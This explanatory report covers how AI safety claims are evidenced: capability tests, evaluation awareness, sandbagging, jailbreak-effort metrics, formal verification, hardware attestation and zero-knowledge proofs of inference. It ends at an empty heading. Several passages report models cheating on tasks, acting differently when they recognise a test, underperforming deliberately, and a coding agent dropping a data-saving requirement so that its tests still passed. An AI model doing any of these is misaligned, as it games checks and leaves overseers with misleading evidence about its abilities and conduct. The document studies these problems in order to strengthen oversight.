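A capability test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't draw out everything the model can do. The difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better instructions, tools or training is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software for running models as agents raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the best model with a basic set-up. AISI spent two weeks improving its own agent for cybersecurity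 tests, and acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Testers can also tune a model so closely to particular questions that its score is too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States, recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with a handful, tune their methods on perhaps 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

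Contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions or answers in training, also tends to raise scores. This may make a model look more dangerous than it is if it has memorised answers about virology, or safer if it has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety test. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

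Models also sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or disabling the checks on their work. NIST warns that this makes a score less useful for decisions about real-world use. NIST uses AI reviewers to search test transcripts for cheating because there are too many for people to read.

Tests also quickly become too easy. In AISI's trends report, models still struggled with the later stages of a simulated network attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have now beaten the hardest such exercise AISI has built. Once a model completes everything in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability.

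### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if a model recognises it and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the difference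 between the two versions is large.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed its performance substantially.

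OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, and it is hard to be sure the real situations were comparable. Still, the experiment with stated purposes suggests that a model's guess about what the testers want can matter more than whether it recognises the test. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming every safety score is too favourable.

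Counting how often models recognise tests doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits and scored how far awareness of being tested influenced its choices. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to link this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust the audit's other results using the 43% figure alone.

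### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is a more serious threat to capability tests, because a model that deliberately does badly can seem to lack a dangerous ability. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when researchers instruct them to. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models sandbagging unprompted. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

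This is also a clean result from a limited search. If the transcripts were independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.11%, but only for sandbagging that a model reasoned about openly and that the monitor would recognise. AISI found that its detection methods became less accurate on a harder task with a larger model, partly because deliberate failures and honest mistakes can look alike. The transcripts are also from 2025 or earlier, and later models may differ. The result is still mildly reassuring, because widespread open sandbagging would probably have shown up.

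### The effort needed to find a failure

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a report that a red team "found a failure" does little to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. The effort needed to find the failure is more informative. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier one and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

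The improvement did not extend to every kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an AISI researcher describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated on the biological risk. More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards either. In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

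In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two models, the estimate was less than $300 each. For the other two, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

| Tester | System and type of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
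|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier of two leading systems, biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | System released six months later, biological | More than 7 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical, biological or cyber | Less than $300 each |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chemical, biological or cyber | None found below about $14,000 |

These figures are much more useful than a pass or fail. A regulator can compare $14,000 with what a likely attacker could afford, and would probably conclude that it might deter a teenager but not a well-funded criminal group. However, the figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak for the first time. AISI's expert took only 10 minutes with the earlier system because a publicly known technique worked, whereas the later system required a new one. If someone published the new technique and the developer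 didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the testers' skill. If a developer gets credit for a jailbreak that took a long time to find, it has a reason to hire slow testers. Having the same team test several systems, as FAR.AI did, reduces this problem because any lack of skill affects every system's result.

### What a report has to disclose

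The most detailed checklist for developers' reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though much of it would suit other tests. The international network's guidance has similar requirements for automated tests.

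| Detail | Why it affects the strength of the evidence | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The result may not apply to the product on sale | STREAM and the international network |
| Methods used to get the best out of the model | A low score may reflect a poor attempt | STREAM and the international network |
| Number of questions and runs, with margins of error | A clean result from 30 trials is much weaker than one from 3,000 | STREAM and the international network |
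| Results under other conditions | The developer may have picked the most flattering set-up | STREAM |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Without one, the developer can explain away any score | STREAM |
| Attackers' hours, budget, skill and access | They determine how likely the search was to find a weakness | No separate item in STREAM |

The last row matters most for red-teaming but has the weakest guidance. STREAM is designed for a different kind of test, and the international network explicitly excludes red-teaming. NIST's recent drafts also focus on other methods. In January 2026, NIST announced draft guidance on automated tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In November, it requested comments by 22 February on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven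 Uplift*, 2026).

Uplift studies can avoid some of the weaknesses of question sets because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. For example, AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

STREAM grades the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer could score full marks for clearly describing a weak test. A clear description is still valuable because readers could see that the test was weak. Some details would help an attacker if published. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

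### Whether red-teaming is for show

Critics can reasonably suspect that some red-teaming is for show. A company could hire a team for a week, exclude its riskiest product, fix a few embarrassing failures, and announce that experts had tested the model. If no result would have delayed the release, the exercise had little influence on the decision to release.

Selective reporting makes a red-team exercise misleading as well as useless. A developer could hire several red teams and publish only a clean report, much as a company can shop for a lenient auditor. McCaslin and colleagues give a subtler example, in which developers publish only the results of tests run with safeguards on, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. They compare this risk to Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests.

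Grading the effort answers part of this criticism well. If a named team with a stated budget reports that it found no successful attack costing less than $14,000, another team can refute the claim by succeeding for $5,000, whereas no such result could refute "Experts extensively tested the model." A regulator could also plant a few known weaknesses in a copy of the system without telling the red team. The share that the team found would give a rough estimate of its chance of finding a real one, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio of a clean result. The estimate would be too high if real weaknesses were harder to find than the planted ones.

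Effort grades don't show whether a developer would have acted on bad results. Two items on McCaslin and colleagues' checklist are more useful for judging this: whether the developer stated in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release. The time allowed matters because a developer that received its red team's findings the evening before a launch probably wasn't planning to change much in response.

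## Formal verification

Formal verification can cover every possible input because it relies on a mathematical proof. By contrast, a red team that tries 3,000 inputs leaves others untested, and an attacker can try one of those. But a proof applies only to what someone has written down in mathematical terms. That is fairly easy for some parts of an AI product, and nobody yet knows how to do it for others.

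### A model, a specification and a proof

In formal verification, the mathematical description of the system is called the model, and the property it must satisfy is the specification. The proof has to cover everything the model can do.

Suppose an AI agent can ask a bank's payment program to send money, and the program must refuse any payment over $10,000 that no employee has approved. The model describes the program's code and how a computer runs it. The specification is that the program sends no money in response to any request above $10,000 that lacks a recorded approval. With a valid proof, the bank knows that no request will get a large unapproved payment through, even if the agent is trying to steal the money.

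The agent might still succeed. If the specification doesn't limit the number of payments, the agent can send a hundred payments of $9,999 without contradicting the proof. If the model assumes that only employees can record approvals, and the agent has an employee's password, the proof no longer applies to the real bank. The proof could also contain a mistake, but this is the easiest problem to deal with because a program called a proof checker can examine every step.

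### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs would reveal no violation, but there are infinitely many pairs.

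The quickest way to attempt a proof is to bound each part separately. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is above 1.5, so it doesn't settle the claim. It is too high because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require *a* and *b* each to be larger than the other.

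Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossibility:

- If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.
- If *b* is at least *a*, the first unit outputs 0, so *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

Every pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the claim holds.

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can settle every claim of the kind it handles. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete. It can prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5, but not the true claim about 1.5. When an incomplete method fails to prove a safety claim, a regulator learns very little about whether the claim is true.

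Case splitting is complete for networks like this one, but it can take far too long. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2^*n* combinations. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10^90. A good program first calculates bounds and splits only the units whose bounds are too loose. This often saves a lot of work, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

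### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs that tried to prove or refute claims about neural networks. The smallest network had about 100 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest had about 138 million.

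| What the network does | Parameters | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice follows a stated rule across a range of aircraft states |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given sensor readings |
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
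| Classifies small images, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels don't change the label |

The winning program settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the claim in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Researchers chose the problems to suit the programs and their time limits, so a developer could not necessarily verify 94% of its own networks. Only 18 of the problems concerned the network with 138 million parameters.

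Even modest networks can be difficult to verify. One image classifier, trained to make verification easy, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. A verifier could prove for only 66% of images that the label would stay correct under small changes to the pixels, and it ran out of time on another 6.6% after 1,000 seconds.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The program that finished fourth gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although the computers that run the networks round numbers off. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

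Frontier models are much larger. Their developers seldom publish exact sizes, but *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, gives a figure of more than a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The method was used to certify that tiny changes to the numbers representing a short text would not change the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment. With a cautious safety margin, it certified this for 40% of the 50 texts tested. A smaller margin certified 54% but allowed false certificates. The tests found none with the larger margin, but this does not prove that the method is sound.

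The claims are also far from what regulators want to know. The sentence classifier in the table is supposed to recognise, among other things, when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a set of known rewordings, so a question worded in an unexpected way may fall outside the box.

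*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet developed adequate mathematical models of how wording changes affect meaning. It also suggests that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. That would help with the problem of model size, but developers would still need to express a useful safety claim mathematically.

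### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of defining harm

Some researchers want to prove claims about what powerful AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates its specification.

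The world model should include every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. How difficult the model is to build depends on the claim. If an AI system controls an insulin pump, engineers need to model only the pump to prove that it never delivers more than a set dose per hour. To prove that the patient's blood sugar never falls dangerously low, they also need to model the patient's metabolism, meals and exercise. To prove that the system "does no harm", they must also decide what counts as harm, since a dose that prevents one danger may increase another. For a general-purpose chatbot, the world model would have to include what millions of users might do with its answers.

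In *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the aims of a British government-funded research programme, Ammann describes one way to define harm more precisely. A specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harm that would have occurred anyway, but it requires predicting what would happen if the system did nothing as well as what would happen if it acted. Ammann also acknowledges that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, and wants the people affected to have a say in those choices.

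Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers couldn't collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker compares the biology that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In an online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of verification replied that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design their systems to be easy to verify. This is a good answer to worries about complicated software, but it doesn't help much with biology, because engineers can't redesign the human body to make it easier to verify.

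Another objection is theoretical. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are computationally intractable. Such results usually concern the worst case, and VNN-COMP shows that programs can solve many practical examples of a problem that is intractable in general. The lack of a good world model is a stronger objection, because more computing power doesn't fix it.

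The British programme began in 2024 with the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had chosen cybersecurity as its first application. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, which funds the programme, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids and water systems. The programme attributes its change of direction to rapid AI progress and politics, not to its critics. Still, engineers can specify a firewall far more easily than they can specify "does no harm".

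### Where proof already works

Proof works best for components with a short specification that rarely changes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. For cryptographic code, the specification can be a published standard, and the proof shows that the code calculates exactly what the standard requires for every key and message. Ordinary tests could miss an arithmetic error that affects one message in a billion billion, but an attacker might look for it. The proof doesn't show that the standard is secure.

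Access control, which determines who may read a file or run a program, is similar. The rules are already written precisely, and a proof can cover every combination of users and permissions. seL4, a verified operating-system core, uses such rules to keep programs separate. According to Ammann, verified components including seL4 withstood prolonged red-team attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter, in the American defence research programme HACMS. The attacks usefully supplemented the proofs because a red team can try to break the assumptions a proof depends on.

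The same methods suit much of the software around an AI model, such as the payment program in the earlier example or the software that confines a model to a test environment. Because the proof is about this surrounding software, it holds even if the model recognises a test or deliberately underperforms, which is a major advantage over red-teaming. But a proof about an agent's permissions supports only the claim that the agent stays within them. An agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email.

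Verified software also runs on other software that may not be verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a common data-compression library, with many unusual inputs. The testing revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in. The error didn't contradict the proof, which didn't cover the runtime, but the program's users were still exposed to it.

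### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, cost was the main obstacle to verifying software. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

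AI has made similar progress in mathematics. Anthropic's model took 11 days to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean could check, which mathematicians had expected to take several years, according to SiliconANGLE. An AI-written program also came second in VNN-COMP. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

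A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A proof from a developer with a reason to lie is as good as one from a university, provided that both prove the same statement. Most other kinds of assurance evidence depend heavily on who produced them. The checker itself can contain errors, and developers found one in Lean's in 2026. Writing several checkers independently reduces this risk, because disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone (Lean, 2026).

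A formal statement is harder to check than its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and the Lean version doesn't exclude it, so setting all three to zero makes the statement false. An expert would notice this quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

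In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI. Xena found that, for around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could have assumed so. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that, in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, the argument Lean checked is different from the one written in English. A theorem can be true, and its Lean proof correct, even if the English argument is wrong. A regulator would face the same problem if a developer explained its safety argument in English and submitted a formal proof of something slightly different.

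A proof can be much stronger evidence that a system meets its specification than that the system is safe. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one false statement in 100,000, and one in ten unsafe systems satisfies its specification because the specification missed the problem. If every safe system gets a proof, the likelihood ratio is about 100,000 for the formal statement but only about 10 for the claim that the system is safe. A better checker would hardly change the second figure, but a specification that missed only one problem in a hundred would raise it to about 100.

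Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in persuading customers that experts are still necessary, but the mathematical examples support their claim. AI agents also have a record of exploiting incomplete requirements. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a database that ran six times faster and still passed its tests after a coding agent dropped the requirement to save data. An agent that chose its own specification could omit the same requirement and still produce a valid proof.

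Developers therefore have less excuse for not verifying their access controls or the code that isolates their models, now that proofs are easier to produce. Easier proofs help much less with claims about what a model will do for its users. In the online discussion mentioned earlier, the supporter of verification predicted that AI would reach a PhD level at proving theorems by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The first prediction was right, and the second has come true for ordinary software but not for world models.

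Checking a very large proof can also require expensive equipment. The Fermat proof contained 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator would need a similar machine of its own to check such a proof independently.

### How aviation lets proof replace some tests

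Aviation has had rules for accepting proofs since 2011. DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying aircraft software, sets more verification objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adds to, modifies and replaces some of these objectives when a developer uses formal methods. For instance, a developer might prove that a function never commands a control surface to move too far, instead of testing the function on hundreds of inputs.

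DO-333 covers three kinds of method, according to Military Embedded Systems. Deductive methods build a proof step by step. Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates limits that are certain to contain the program's real behaviour, much like the interval bounds in the small network. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) presents three case studies that use different classes of formal method to satisfy DO-178C's objectives.

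Joyce (2011) explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that a proof counts towards certification only if it is "at least as good as" the conventional approach. The developer must write the model and specification in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary, because a proof about code can't show that the computer running it works as the model assumes.

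The developer may also have to show that the verification program is reliable enough to justify skipping the work it replaces, a process called tool qualification. NASA's *DO 330 case studies* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so the agency paid for simulated qualifications to find out whether qualifying such tools was feasible. This requirement would suit AI-written proofs fairly well, because a developer could seek qualification for a small proof checker instead of the AI model that wrote the proof.

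DO-333 requires the developer to show that a particular proof can do the job of particular tests, rather than ranking proof above testing in general. The Common Criteria scheme for IT products, by contrast, requires formal methods at its highest levels. Under a rule like DO-333, an AI developer could replace many tests of its payment limits with a proof, but it would still have to test whether its model gives dangerous chemical advice.

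## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

A proof about a program, or an audit of a model, helps the public only if the company runs the same program or model. Outsiders usually can't tell, because they see only the system's answers. A company might swap the audited model for a cheaper one, or deploy the wrong version by mistake. Hardware attestation addresses this problem with a signed report from a chip, while zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics. AAL-4, the highest of the AI Assurance Levels proposed in January 2026, relies on such tools.

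### Remote attestation step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one machine can check what another has loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. The procedure relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing one number in a model's weights would change their hash.

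If a regulator wanted to check an AI company's server, the steps would be:

1. **Root key.** The chip's manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and vouches for it with a certificate. RFC 9334 calls the manufacturer the "endorser".
2. **Measurement.** When the server starts, code in permanent memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that loads the model. No program gets to report its own hash.
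3. **Random number.** The "verifier", which could be a computer at the regulator's office, sends the server a number that nobody could have predicted.
4. **Signed report.** The server, or "attester", returns the hashes and the random number, signed with the chip's key.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with reference values, such as the hash that auditors recorded for the model they tested.
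6. **Decision.** The "relying party", here the regulator, applies its own policy to the result. It might let the service continue or ask the company for an explanation.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old report. It shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number, but not when the chip took the measurements. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a machine may save values at start-up and sign them much later. A regulator that cares about changes made while the server is running therefore needs measurements that cover those changes.

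### What a valid report proves

If every step succeeds, nobody has stolen the key and the hardware works as intended, the regulator knows that a genuine chip was running this exact software and model. This is no evidence that the model is safe, because the chip would also sign the hash of a model that helps with cyberattacks.

The report also covers only what someone arranged to measure. If the hash includes the model's weights but not its filters, the company could remove the filters and the hash would still match. A report about one server also doesn't show what the company's other servers are running, so the company could keep the audited model on the server it shows the regulator and send most customers to a server running a different model.

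Within these limits, attestation is well suited to showing that the deployed model is the one the auditors tested. Otherwise, a regulator mostly has to rely on the company's word. If the company updates the model, the attestation will no longer match the tested version, so the regulator will know that the audit may no longer apply.

Attestation normally comes with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. This protection used to make AI workloads slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, using models with up to 397 billion parameters on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, the protection slowed inference (running a trained model)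 by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. With standard software, the performance loss could be 30–40%, mostly for avoidable reasons.

Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai. Nvidia reports a similar result for inference, but it sells the chips. A test by someone with less at stake would therefore be useful. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed that the protection works.

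### Attestable audits

A chip can also sign a test result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, and the auditor won't hand over its test questions, because the developer might train the model on them.

The developer and the auditor each send their material, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment. Software there runs the test and releases only an overall score, along with a signed report that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The report goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to the public, a second trusted environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log before answering any queries. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the model and its score.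 A user who received a harmful answer could take that record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Running the model in the protected environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Much of the difference was because the protected environment used general-purpose processors. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that the protection would add far less to the cost on recent AI chips.

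Because memory was limited, the test also used a compressed copy of the model. The copy answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although some other settings differed too. Its rate of toxic answers was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model. The procedure can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the original would get the same score, which the developer would have to establish with more tests.

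An attestable audit makes it much harder to fake a score or attach it to the wrong model, but it doesn't make the test any better. If the questions are too easy, or the model recognises them as a test and behaves unusually well, the chip will still sign the misleading result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove that the committed model produced a particular answer to a given question. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip.

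The main difficulty is checking an enormous calculation without repeating it. Many systems use a method called sumcheck, because most of the work in a neural network consists of adding up long lists of products. In a tiny example, a developer claims that the values of *g*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + *b* + 3*ab* add up to 9 when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6.)

1. The developer adds up over *b* and sends the result as a formula in *a*, which is 7*a* + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
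2. The checker picks a random value for *a*, say 5, where the formula gives 36. The developer sends *g*(5, *b*) = 16*b* + 10. Its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36.
3. The checker picks a random value for *b*, say 3, where the formula gives 58. It then calculates *g*(5, 3) directly and also gets 58.

A developer who claimed that the sum was 10 would have to send a false formula. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula agrees with the true one at no more than one point. In real systems, the checker chooses from so many numbers that it is extremely unlikely to pick that point. The method saves no work with four terms, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In a real proof, the commitment stops the developer from making up the value needed for the final step.

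Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported performance figures for several systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for its own system. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What the developer proves | System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
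|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| A whole generated text | DeepProve | 270 million | About 1 minute per 86 tokens |
| One step of fine-tuning | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A model's score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

Xia and colleagues also list a much faster speed, taken from a vendor's blog post, of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If other teams can match that speed, proofs of inference will become practical for many services. But a frontier model with a trillion parameters is more than 30 times as large.

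Methods that need less computation check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a method that takes milliseconds with zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method checks the calculation only along a path through the network, so one check could miss a discrepancy elsewhere. The check also reveals the weights on that path.

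A regulator might need proofs of only a few answers, picked at random, provided the company had to record a commitment for every answer before learning which ones the regulator would pick. A company that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers would have about a 96% chance of being caught in a random sample of 30.

### Proofs of training

Some claims concern how a developer made a model, such as which data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would expose a developer that swapped in forbidden data, skipped updates or changed the declared settings. The data stays secret. The proof applies to the declared fine-tuning run, so it can't show that the developer did no other training.

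Proving the whole training of a large model is currently impractical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the ones before it. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old image classifier. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Proofs also need a lot of memory. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a language model with 7 billion parameters requires about 2.9 terabytes in total. The computation fits on one chip only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

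Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove the finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the score. They call this a proof of training, but it proves a test result, much as an attestable audit does, and is no evidence of what data the developer used or how long it trained the model.

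Even this is slow for a thorough test. At 131 seconds each, 3,000 questions of 512 tokens would take one chip about four and a half days, and that estimate leaves out some of the operations. A developer could easily afford to do this for a model with 13 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it would work for a model a hundred times larger.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

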